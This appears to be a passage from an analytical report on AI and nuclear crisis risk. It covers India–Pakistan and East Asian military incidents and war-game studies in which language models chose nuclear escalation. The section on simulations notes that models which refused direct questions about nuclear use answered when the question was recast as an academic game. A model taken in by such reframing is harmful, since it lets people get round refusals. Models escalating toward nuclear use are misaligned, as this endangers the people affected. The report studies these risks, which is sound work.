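In a speech on 12 May 2025, Prime Minister Modi said that India would answer any future terrorist attack on its own terms, would not give in to "nuclear blackmail" and would no longer distinguish between terrorists and the governments that support them. Indian officials had already told journalists that India would regard such an attack as an act of war. Taken literally, the policy lets a small armed group start a conflict between two nuclear-armed states and leaves little time to establish who sent the group.

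India has not applied the policy automatically. On 10 November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than ten people. The Indian cabinet called it terrorism, but India did not strike Pakistan. The next day a suicide bomber killed a dozen people in Islamabad, and Pakistan's prime minister blamed groups backed by India. India rejected the charge, and neither attack led to a military exchange. Both governments evidently still investigate an attack before deciding how to respond, whatever their speeches imply. However, the Delhi bombing was harder than the Pahalgam attack to present as coming from across the border, because the first suspects lived in India.

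In response to the missile exchange, Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif announced in August 2025 that Pakistan would create an Army Rocket Force Command for conventional missiles. Pakistan's ballistic missiles had inflicted little visible damage in May, and a larger force could overwhelm Indian defences by firing more at once. A separate command might help India tell conventional units from nuclear ones if the two use different missiles and bases, but it would not help an Indian radar operator who has only a few minutes after a launch to guess what a ballistic missile is carrying.

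A constitutional amendment in November 2025 put Munir, by then a field marshal, at the head of all three services. It also created a commander of the National Strategic Command, who must come from the army. The prime minister appoints this commander on Munir's recommendation. Munir therefore has more influence over both conventional and nuclear forces. That could make it easier to keep those forces separate in a crisis, but it also leaves fewer senior officers with the independence to question a bad assessment.

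Both countries are buying more of the equipment they used in the conflict. In June 2025 India signed emergency contracts worth about 20 billion rupees for equipment including drones, loitering munitions and counter-drone systems. Pakistan raised its defence budget by about 20 per cent the same month. According to Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), Sahni said in October that the Indian army expected to have its own language model within six months. This announcement is weak evidence that the model is now in use. SIPRI's researchers expect Pakistan's nuclear arsenal to grow over the next decade because it is developing new delivery systems and accumulating fissile material.

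BOOM's investigators found a group of X accounts, apparently based in Pakistan, that kept producing deepfakes of Indian commanders after the fighting ended. In one from November 2025, the head of India's air force seemed to criticise his government hours after an Indian fighter crashed at the Dubai Air Show. New Kerala's *Govt Debunks Deepfake Video of Defence Secretary, Blames Pakistan Propaganda* describes another, in which India's defence secretary appeared to admit that Pakistan had jammed Indian systems on 10 May 2025. After a year of practice on the same few faces, forgers will probably make better deepfakes in the next crisis, while officials on both sides will have had more practice at denying them.

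## Military encounters around Taiwan and Korea as evidence for East Asia

The evidence from East Asia comes from encounters, exercises and near misses, because the region has had no recent war between nuclear-armed states comparable to the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. These incidents show how armed forces behave while both governments still expect peace, but not how China would react to losing missile launchers or how an American president would react to the sinking of an aircraft carrier. The most detailed counts and videos also come from the US and Taiwanese governments, which choose what to release.

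### The underwater drone of 2016

On 15 December 2016 an American survey ship, USNS Bowditch, was recovering two underwater drones in the South China Sea, about 90 kilometres off the Philippines. Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* reports that a Chinese navy submarine rescue ship launched a small boat and took one of them. The Pentagon's protest, reprinted in Small Wars Journal's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Incident*, described the drone as an unclassified "ocean glider" that measured salinity, water temperature and the speed of sound. China returned it four days later, near where it had been seized. DoD News' *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Return of U.S. Navy* (2016) adds that the glider had just finished a pre-programmed route and that Washington considered it a vessel with sovereign immunity.

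The glider's purpose was ambiguous. Navies need to know how sound travels through a stretch of water before they can find submarines in it, and China's missile submarines are based on the South China Sea, so a routine survey could also be preparation for hunting part of China's nuclear force. This glider only followed a programmed route, but a glider with software to recognise and follow submarines could look the same from a ship. A navy that suspected such software would have more reason to seize the next glider and open it.

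The incident stayed limited, as SIPRI's experts later predicted incidents involving uncrewed vehicles in East Asia would. It is a poor test of that prediction, because the experts met in 2018 and may have had this incident in mind.

### The balloon and the refused call

In early 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February, a week after it entered US airspace, according to a Reuters report, *China declined US request for call between defense chiefs after balloon shootdown*. Washington said the balloon was spying, while China said it was a weather balloon blown off course by the wind and offered what CNN (2023) called a rare expression of "regret".

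The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, immediately after the shootdown. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* describes a special hotline meant for such moments and says the call went unanswered. China's defence ministry later confirmed that it had refused. Its spokesman said the American action had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for dialogue (The Washington Times, 2023). The call therefore failed because of a political decision in Beijing, which better equipment would not have changed.

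The balloon had no crew to question, and balloons do drift, so outsiders could not dismiss China's explanation from the flight path alone. Software that steers a drone would create a similar doubt. If the drone crossed a border, its owner could blame a navigation error, and the other government could not easily tell whether the crossing had been ordered. Even the owner might not know until engineers had examined the logs. The balloon was slow and unarmed, so Washington could watch it for days. A fast drone heading for a missile base would leave only minutes to respond, so a refused call would matter much more.

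Contacts between the American and Chinese armed forces improved in 2024 but remained unreliable. Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded American forces in the region, said in October 2023 that China had accepted none of his requests to talk in two and a half years. In September 2024 his command held a video call with China's Southern Theater Command. Officers also met twice that year under an agreement on safety at sea, and the two defence ministries held talks on crisis communication. But China rejected a meeting with Austin in November and ignored or refused a call from the top American general late in the year. These details come from the US Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), which concludes that Beijing uses military contacts to reward or punish Washington. The balloon affair supports that conclusion. If it is right,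 the hotline is most likely to fail just after an American action that angers China, when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

### Close intercepts and false identities

Chinese pilots made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and October 2023, more than in the previous ten years. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, gave this count at a briefing covered in Garamone's *U.S. Accuses China of Conducting 'Centralized, Concerted' Campaign of Harassment of Aircraft*. The total was nearly 300 with allied aircraft included. The count covers reckless manoeuvres, flares and approaches that were too fast or too close. The US Department of Defense's *Department of Defense Releases Declassified Images, Videos of Coercive and Risky PLA* describes a May 2022 case in which a fighter crossed under an American aircraft's nose, disappeared from the pilot's view,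 and came back to within 15 feet to the side and 10 feet below.

Ships have had similar encounters. ASPI's *China's air and maritime coercion*, an Australian record of such incidents, lists a June 2023 incident in which a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American one. In April 2026 the US defence intelligence chief, General Adams, said that unsafe actions had continued. His examples included a Chinese ship pointing a laser at a German aircraft and flares released near an Australian patrol aircraft (Washington Times, 2026).

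The 2023 count does not include how many patrols the United States and its allies flew. If they had doubled their flights, the number of intercepts could have doubled without any change in Chinese behaviour. None of the 300 intercepts is known to have caused a collision. The risk per intercept is therefore unlikely to be above 1 per cent, because at 1 per cent there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of 300 intercepts without a collision. But at 150 intercepts a year, even a 0.2 per cent risk would lead to a collision about every three years on average.

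Replacing the crewed patrol aircraft with drones would make a collision less deadly but could make one more likely. A fighter pilot may take more risks near an aircraft with nobody in it. Two pilots at close range can also see each other and react to small movements. If a drone's software turned it sharply to avoid a collision, the pilot beside it might mistake the turn for an attack.

Aircraft can also broadcast a false identity. Since August 2025 a large Chinese military drone has made at least 23 flights over the South China Sea while transmitting the registration numbers of other aircraft, including a Belarusian cargo plane and a British Typhoon fighter. Analysts told the Taipei Times (2026) that China may be testing decoys for an invasion of Taiwan. In 2020 China's foreign ministry appeared to confirm a Beijing think tank's report that American spy planes had posed as Malaysian aircraft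 near the Chinese coast, according to the South China Morning Post. Malaysia did not confirm this.

A program that relied on the transponder alone would have listed the Chinese drone as a fighter from a third nuclear-armed state. A program that compared the signal with the aircraft's speed, size and radar return could detect the false identity, since a slow, long-endurance drone does not fly like a Typhoon. AI would therefore help if its designers expected deception, but it would do harm if officers saw only a label presented as certain.

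On 17 January 2026 a Chinese reconnaissance drone flew over the Pratas Islands, a small Taiwanese outpost. Bloomberg's report, relayed in *China sends a military drone into Taiwan's airspace for the first time*, quotes China as calling the flight "legitimate and lawful". According to Fan (2026), in *Chinese drone enters Pratas airspace*, Taiwan's forces saw the drone approach at 5.41 am, it entered the airspace at 5.44, and it left at 5.48 after radio warnings. It stayed above the range of the islands' weapons. Taiwanese officers could not tell from this whether the warnings had worked, because a drone on a programmed route would have left at 5.48 regardless. Its departure is therefore weak evidence that China will back down when challenged.

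### Exercises around Taiwan

Large Chinese exercises make it harder to recognise an attack because they use the same ships and aircraft an attack would. In May 2024, China's Joint Sword 2024A exercise included Taiwan's offshore islands and the Chinese coast guard for the first time. Another exercise followed in October. On 29 December 2025, China began Justice Mission 2025, the sixth such exercise since 2022, less than two weeks after Washington announced an $11.1 billion arms sale to Taiwan. Chinese forces practised blockading ports, and their spokesman called the exercise a "stern warning" to separatists and outside powers. According to The Irish Times' *China launches live-fire drills around Taiwan, simulating blockade of key ports* (2025), Taiwanese analysts fear that the exercises increasingly look like preparations for an invasion.

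The Maritime Executive's *China Launches Massive Naval Drill Simulating Blockade of Taiwan* (2025) points out that, with forces already in place, China could switch from an exercise to an attack in minutes rather than days. The Chinese command also published a video about the exercise, labelled as AI-made, and its publicity showed drones aimed at sites in Taiwan. The label mattered because viewers in Taipei or Washington might have believed an attack had begun if someone had posted similar images anonymously as live footage.

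In 2026 China relied more on activity that it either did not announce in advance or called routine. In early November it had more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the region at one point, according to a senior Taiwanese security official quoted in The Straits Times' *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*. The official said that this was more than in Justice Mission 2025 and that crews had simulated attacks on cities. China described its aircraft carrier's part as routine. Lee and Torode's *Chinese military tests new Taiwan landing tactics in coastal drills* reports, based on satellite images, that Chinese forces also practised landing troops that month across an 800-metre floating bridge made from civilian vessels. On 30 November Taiwan condemned another Chinese coast guard patrol off its east coast. The Straits Times' *Taiwan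 condemns post-election Chinese coast guard patrol* counts at least seven patrols that China had publicised since June.

Warning software needs a baseline of normal activity, and China keeps changing it. A program might count Chinese vessels near Taiwan and raise an alarm above a set number. If that number were 60, the alarm would have been sounding when officials counted about 70 vessels on 13 November, and operators would soon have learned to ignore it. Raising the limit to 120 would probably have kept the alarm silent all month, but the program would then miss an attack that began with 90 ships. A better program would look for activity that exercises seldom include, such as hospitals clearing beds or units drawing large stocks of live ammunition. China could rehearse those too, though at greater cost.

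The Taiwanese official also said that a Chinese submarine had launched an intercontinental missile from the Yellow Sea into the Chinese mainland during the November exercise. The claim rests on this one anonymous source. If it is true, American warning crews had to interpret the launch of a nuclear-capable missile while a large Chinese fleet was at sea. They would have had to track the missile before its path inland showed that it was not aimed at the United States. Russia notified Washington before it fired the Oreshnik in 2024, but the Straits Times' account does not mention any such notice from China.

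### The DF-26 and entanglement

In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have strong conventional military reasons to attack China's DF-26 missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. The Department of War estimates that Chinese strikes would probably be effective up to 1,500–2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800–3,700 kilometres) from the mainland. Intermediate-range missiles such as the DF-26 are designed for these distances, so American commanders would want to destroy the launchers before they fired again.

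Chinese officers would learn that they had lost launchers, some of which might have had nuclear warheads, and perhaps contact with a command post. They could not tell at first whether the Americans were protecting their ships or starting to disarm China. As a precaution, they might move the remaining missiles out of their bases and prepare the nuclear ones. American satellites would detect this, and analysts in Washington might conclude that China was about to use a nuclear weapon. The analysts would have a specific reason to fear this, because Erickson (2025), in his summary of the Pentagon's study, lists the DF-26 as a logical carrier for precise nuclear strikes of less than 10 kilotons.

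China could misread attacks on its command posts and satellites in the same way. Saalman cites research for the US Air Force institute that describes China's missile force as having a "dual deterrence, dual operations" mission, with both nuclear and conventional tasks. A nuclear order would probably bypass regional headquarters, but the researchers expect data from China's warning sensors to pass through joint command posts at that level. If the United States bombed one of these posts to stop attacks on its ships, it might leave the launch order's route intact but cut off part of China's missile warning. Jamming satellites to hide an aircraft carrier could also cut off some of that warning, because the Department of War expects some of China's new satellite networks to combine communications, early warning and targeting.

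Automatic target recognition can reduce this danger or increase it. A missile in its tube may look the same whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional, so the software would have to rely on other clues, such as extra guards or special storage buildings. If a force had 50 conventional launchers and ten nuclear ones, and the software labeled nine out of ten of each type correctly, it would label 46 launchers as conventional, one of them wrongly. An American commander who attacked only those 46 would destroy one nuclear launcher, whereas attacking all 60 would destroy ten.

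The same software would also produce a list of 14 launchers labelled as nuclear, nine of them correctly. An attacker planning a disarming strike would want this list. Chinese planners could not know whether the United States would use it to avoid those launchers or to hit them, and they could respond by giving conventional units the same guards and buildings as nuclear ones. That would protect the nuclear launchers but make an accidental attack on them more likely.

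According to Saalman, Chinese experts fear that AI could weaken deterrence, intensify escalation and lead to nuclear use. But the 2018 Tsinghua University report also argued that better reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information when rivals distrust each other. An academic at Dalian Maritime University wrote in 2022 that AI could reduce misjudgement by making early warning more reliable. In the DF-26 case, this optimism would be justified if Chinese sensors could quickly show that American strikes had avoided nuclear units, but that is difficult, however good the sensors are, because nuclear and conventional launchers are mixed together.

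The Department of War is more concerned about Chinese confidence. It sees a "growing confidence and comfort" with escalation in recent Chinese military texts, and describes a doctrine of "war control", under which commanders manage the pace, scale and intensity of a conflict. If this American reading of the texts is accurate, entanglement is more dangerous, because China cannot control how Washington interprets a missile unit's movements. American satellites are entangled too, since the ones that watch for conventional missiles also watch for nuclear ones, and Chinese texts recommend attacking an enemy's sensors and command networks early in a war.

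Bombers create the same uncertainty in peacetime. In November 2024 two Chinese H-6N bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons, flew with Russian bombers over the Sea of Japan and the East China Sea. This was the first time China had used nuclear-capable bombers in a joint patrol with Russia. As with Russia's cruise missiles, recognising the aircraft would not reveal what kind of warhead was on board.

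### Drones and the leadership in Korea

The danger in Korea centres on North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. A 2022 North Korean law ties nuclear retaliation to an attack on the country's command, and South Korea has plans to strike the North's leaders, so a drone over Pyongyang is more threatening than one over the Pratas Islands.

South Korean drones flew over Pyongyang in October 2024, and no war followed. Such flights do not need AI. Pyongyang is roughly 150 kilometres from the border, about an hour's flight for a drone travelling at 150 km/h. If radar operators first noticed the drone 10 kilometres from the city centre, they would have four minutes to decide whether it carried a camera, leaflets or a bomb. The outcome in 2024 suggests that North Korea does not treat every intrusion over its capital as an attempt to kill Kim Jong Un. The episode is weaker evidence of how Kim would react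 if a drone exploded near him during a crisis.

AI could make Kim easier to find by combining satellite images, intercepted calls and the movements of his guards. He could respond by moving more often, using radios and telephones less, and delegating more authority. All three would make him harder to kill, but moving more and communicating less would also make it harder for his officers to reach him. An officer who lost contact with Kim because Kim was hiding might conclude that Kim was dead and start the retaliation that the law describes.

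North Korean state media said that the drones Kim watched in March 2025 used AI, but how well they work is unknown. If they can keep steering towards a target after losing their radio link, as some drones in Ukraine can, jamming might not stop them and North Korean operators could not call them back. South Korean officers would also have to decide whether a large drone attack was meant to distract them from a missile launch. Their pre-emption plan depends on recognising a launch early, so they would have a reason to assume that the attack was a distraction.

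### How a crisis might start

| | Taiwan | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Likely beginning | An exercise that turns into a blockade, or a collision during one | A drone flight, strike or exercise that North Korea mistakes for an attack on Kim |
| First nuclear forces in danger | DF-26 launchers and shared command posts | Potentially the whole arsenal and the person who controls it |
| Most dangerous use of AI | Finding missile launchers and labelling their warheads | Tracking Kim, and predicting a North Korean launch |
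| Main reason to wait | China could lose many launchers and still retaliate | Nuclear war would probably end Kim's rule |

Close encounters around Taiwan are frequent, but before one led to nuclear use, China would have to attack or blockade the island, the United States would have to join the fighting, and American forces would have to hit targets on the mainland. Governments could stop at each point if they were willing to talk to each other. General Adams judged in April 2026 that the costs and risks of forcing unification probably still outweighed the benefits for China.

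A crisis in Korea could pass through fewer stages, because both Korean governments plan for pre-emption and a mistaken warning on either side could lead directly to missile launches. North Korea's small arsenal also gives it more reason than China to fire early. China may have limited influence over North Korea. The Department of War describes relations between the two as notably cool in 2024, with only one senior Chinese visit.

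A crisis over Taiwan could also cause one in Korea. The United States would probably send more bombers, ships and surveillance aircraft to the region, and some might operate from Japan or South Korea. North Korean officers, or software trained to recognise preparations for an attack, could misidentify this buildup as the start of an attack on Pyongyang.

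## War games and simulations with people and language models

No government has said it took advice from a language model during a nuclear crisis, so researchers study the possibility in games and experiments. Some put people and models in the same war game. Others have models play the leaders on both sides, or ask a model to pick one answer to a question about a crisis.

### The experiments of 2024

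Two studies from 2024 shaped later work, although companies have since replaced the models involved. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues tested five models. In each simulation, eight countries run by models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to war, over 14 simulated days. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began in peace. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, sometimes to nuclear use.

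In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues had 107 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan, then ran the game with language models in the experts' place. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options, so it could not show whether experts and models differ on nuclear use. But it compared people and models directly, which the larger nuclear experiments since then have not done.

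### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, put three newer models in charge of nuclear-armed states: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One side had 1,944 nuclear warheads and better technology, and the other had 347 warheads and a larger army. Payne based the two sides loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

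On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time. Payne adapted the 30 available actions from the 44-step "escalation ladder" of the cold war strategist Herman Kahn. Each action had a score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions in words. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given step at least once.

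| Step | Score | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 125 | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 450 | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 850 | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1,000 | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The exception was a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Three games reached strategic nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action that a rule simulating accidents escalated to all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

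Twelve of the games had a deadline and nine did not. GPT-5.2's play changed most between the two. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons only 17 per cent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in all eight games and won six. In one of these it held back for 18 turns, then ordered several tactical strikes on turn 19, as time ran out. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline.

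Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. GPT-5.2's open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power, while its deadline games included fear of a first strike and threats to the regime's survival. Chance is a less likely explanation. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, and all six wins came in the eight games with deadlines. If the wins had fallen at random, that would happen only about 3 per cent of the time.

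### Why the games turned nuclear

News coverage made the results sound more uniform than they were. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gave the figure of 95 per cent for nuclear threats, while Payne's paper also gives it for tactical nuclear use. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the study had not been peer-reviewed. Both figures are percentages of games rather than decisions, and an average game had about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 5 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 80 per cent of games would include it at least once. According to a forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, Payne's data show that tactical use and anything above it made up at most 11 per cent of any model's actions.

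The post's main objection is to the accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with an action up to three steps higher, never with a milder one. By the post's count, there were 46 accidents in the 21 games. Payne explains that accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars, yet he counts those wars as GPT-5.2's in his table and says in some footnotes that the model chose them.

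The rules also reward escalation. The side that takes the more forceful action gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. Both sides lose forces in nuclear combat, but civilian deaths do not affect who wins. A model that tries to win under these rules has a reason to use nuclear weapons that a real leader would not have.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe a game they ran that supports this explanation. Models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves in free text. They found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each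 version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell whether the difference from Payne's results comes from the lack of assigned goals or the lack of a menu of moves.

Payne's prompts may have had a similar effect. One scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude repeated it as a reason to press its advantage. Payne nicknames Gemini "The Madman" partly because it described its unpredictability as a tool. But in one passage, Gemini attributed this unpredictability to its "intuitive with bravado" style, a phrase from the leader profile it had been given, so some of what looks like a model's personality is a role that the experimenter wrote.

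Another possible cause is the models' training text. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that this text contains much about coercion and deterrence and comparatively little about de-escalation. Payne also suggests that Cold War writing about usable tactical weapons may have influenced the models. They may have learned much more from nuclear war planners than from diplomats who settled crises, because diplomats publish less.

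Payne answers some of these objections in his paper. He argues that a recognisable historical setting is useful because it lets a model draw on what it has learned. Each model also played both sides, and its typical behaviour persisted whichever leader it played. He adds that the three models should have behaved alike if the cold war setting had determined the results. This is a good reason to think the models differ from one another, but it does not show that the high overall rate of nuclear use would persist under different rules, because every model played under the same ones.

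### A later test of eight models

The largest test since then suggests that the format matters a great deal. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight models: GPT-5.2 again, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and other details, asked every question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

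All eight models chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of these answers. GPT-5.2 chose it in fewer than one in 10,000, although it had used tactical nuclear weapons in every one of Payne's deadline games. Counting games instead of answers cannot explain the whole gap. Jensen and colleagues asked for advice on a single decision, while Payne asked the model to win a contest over many turns. The comparison supports League and Dawson's explanation but does not prove it, because the scenarios and menus also differed.

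Nuclear threats were much more common than nuclear use. In one scenario, Chinese conventional strikes had destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal, and Gemini was told that some people favoured a high-yield nuclear strike. It rejected a strike as disproportionate and recommended a nuclear threat. Across all the escalation scenarios, the share of answers with a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, and it also varied by country.

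| Country being advised | Average nuclear threat or use | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.6% | 5.5–12.6% |
| China | 12.3% | 6.4–19.6% |
| North Korea | 31.1% | 13.8–55.0% |
| Russia | 16.9% | 10.8–28.1% |
| United Kingdom | 13.8% | 8.5–22.4% |
| France | 16.8% | 9.0–26.6% |
| India | 11.2% | 6.0–16.3% |
| Pakistan | 19.9% | 8.9–34.6% |

Some of these differences may reflect real doctrine, since Pakistan and North Korea both keep the option of using nuclear weapons first. But doctrine doesn't explain why the models recommended nuclear options more often to China and India, which pledge no first use, than to the United States, which does not. An earlier benchmark, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, looked at force in general and found the opposite pattern, with models most aggressive when they played the United States. A model may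 associate the United States with frequent conventional interventions and North Korea with nuclear threats, because that is what people write about them.

The answers also varied between runs. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model had a 20 per cent chance of recommending a nuclear option each time, an officer who asked five times would have a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one such recommendation. An officer who already favoured a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommended one.

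Jensen and colleagues tested the criticism of menus by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. The models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers. Across all four domains they proposed 40 alternatives, most of which reviewers judged close to the model's usual answer, often with conditions attached. The menu distorted answers to the arms control questions more. The models chose "None of the above" in 14 of 24 answers to those questions, and each time they proposed conditional cooperation, which the original menu omitted.

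### Games set in East Asia and Europe

The most detailed simulations of a particular war are set in East Asia. Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* (RUSI, 2026) describes two studies of American nuclear strategy, one covering a war with China over Taiwan in 2030 and the other a conflict with China and Russia in several theatres in 2035. Keay gave a language model military doctrine, historical cases and findings from war games, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. He ran the scenarios hundreds of times under different conditions.

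In Keay's simulations, a side tended to use nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose the conventional war in one theatre, rather than when the state itself was collapsing. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and most wars ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining under severe damage. Keay does not name the model or publish rates, so it is unclear how often first use occurred. He says that human tabletop exercises supported the result, but he had given the model findings from war games and it may have repeated them, which weakens that support.

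The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, used GPT-5.1 to extend a tabletop exercise called Azure Dragon. The study compared a baseline with three alternatives: a larger American nuclear force, American first use, and a Chinese nuclear strike on Guam. This design cannot test alternatives outside that set, such as a negotiated limit on missiles.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on a November 2025 war game in which ChatGPT played Russia. The National Security Institute at George Mason University brought together 15 defence attachés and senior officers from NATO states for the game. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil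 and staged media footage. These moves divided the allies over whether to keep pressing or hold back.

In Wolfe's game, ChatGPT played Russia without making a nuclear threat and stayed below open conflict. Specialists on Russia found it more methodical than the real government, which they associated with sudden, theatrical risks. Wolfe attributes this partly to the prompt, which told the model to treat escalation as a drawback. Payne's rules rewarded escalation, and his models used nuclear weapons. This difference is what one would expect if the instructions drive much of the behaviour, though a single game with an old model cannot establish a general rule.

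Survey experiments with people test how they react to automation in an opponent's nuclear forces. Payne cites Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), who asked British members of parliament and the British public about a crisis in which Russia invades Estonia. Nuclear threats could seem more credible if an automated system would carry them out, because a leader who has given up control cannot easily back down. If real leaders react the same way, a government could have a reason to automate its nuclear forces even if the software were no faster or more accurate than its officers.

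The studies cover the regions unevenly. East Asia has several simulations and a direct comparison with human experts, while Europe has the Arctic game and the British surveys. Of these nuclear experiments, only the one by Jensen and colleagues includes India and Pakistan by name. It varies which country the model advises but does not describe mediators, the two countries' domestic politics or the short missile flight times between them.

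### What a simulation can establish

Experiments of this kind can show how a particular model responds and which changes to the situation alter its choices. Deadlines, objectives, the country being advised and the language used all seem to matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same history of a fictional dispute in different languages, then asked them to choose an action from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, but all nine answered when Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Such refusals are therefore weak protection when a staff uses a model for war-gaming.

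Running a simulation more times makes the result more precise but does not remove a bias in the model. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game, and a thousand more runs would probably have produced the same result. The explanations that language models write should also be read with caution. Payne made his models write their assessments before they chose an action, so they could not invent the reasons afterwards. Even so, GPT-5.2 often described its position as deteriorating and then did little about it.

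No simulation of this kind can show how a state would act, because researchers could check a model's predictions of nuclear decisions only against nuclear wars between nuclear-armed states, and there have been none. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* adds that no current model or simulation can represent a whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. Panda and Reddie conclude that games played only by AI reveal more about the AI than about how people would fight. League and Dawson agree but think such games are still worth running, because future decisions may come from people and AI together. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the goals and the available actions. That would settle much of the dispute over where the escalation comes from, at little expense.

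Nazir and Imtiaz overstate Payne's findings when they write that his study "proved" that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons. The models in the later benchmark almost always avoided nuclear use. It is more accurate to conclude that a model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of its restraint in another. Companies also replace models within months, and Payne leaves open whether the patterns he found will persist in newer versions.

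### If staffs used such models for advice

In a war over Taiwan, American officers might describe the situation to a model in terms of a deadline, such as the hours left before Chinese troops secured a port. Payne's results suggest that this wording alone could produce more aggressive advice. If Keay's pattern holds, a model would also be most likely to bring up nuclear use when the United States was losing ships and bases but its own survival was not at stake. Officers could check for this by asking the same question without the deadline and comparing the advice from several models.

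The larger danger in Korea is that American or South Korean analysts might use a model to predict what Kim Jong Un will do. The models recommended nuclear options to North Korea about three times as often as to the United States in otherwise similar scenarios. They may be right about North Korea, but Jensen and colleagues could not test that. South Korea plans to strike first if it sees signs of a nuclear attack, so a model that exaggerated the North's readiness to use nuclear weapons could help start a war.

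NATO could face the opposite problem if its officers practised against a calm and methodical Russia played by AI, because they might be poorly prepared for real nuclear threats. If they used a model that overpredicted threats, they might mistake ordinary Russian signalling for strike preparations. Allies could also receive conflicting advice from the same software. The models recommended nuclear options to France nearly twice as often as to the United States, and the benchmark did not offer consulting allies as an option.

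In South Asia, missiles arrive within minutes, which is too little time for a language model to usefully advise either government. Its influence would come earlier, when staffs prepare plans and decide what to expect of each other. Nazir and Imtiaz warn that planners who see a pre-emptive strike succeed in six of ten simulations may assume the same odds in a real crisis. The models in the benchmark also recommended nuclear threats or use to Pakistan in about one answer in five, compared with one in nine for India. An Indian planner who took this as a forecast would have more reason to plan an early attack on Pakistan's weapons. A Pakistani planner who expected India to reason this way would have more reason to disperse those weapons at the first sign of a crisis.

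## Agreements and votes on AI and nuclear weapons

Governments have mostly responded to worries about AI and nuclear weapons by promising that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The wording of these promises shows which limits each rival will accept in public. A refusal to sign can reveal more than a signature, because a government can easily sign when nobody can check whether it complies.

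### The United States and China

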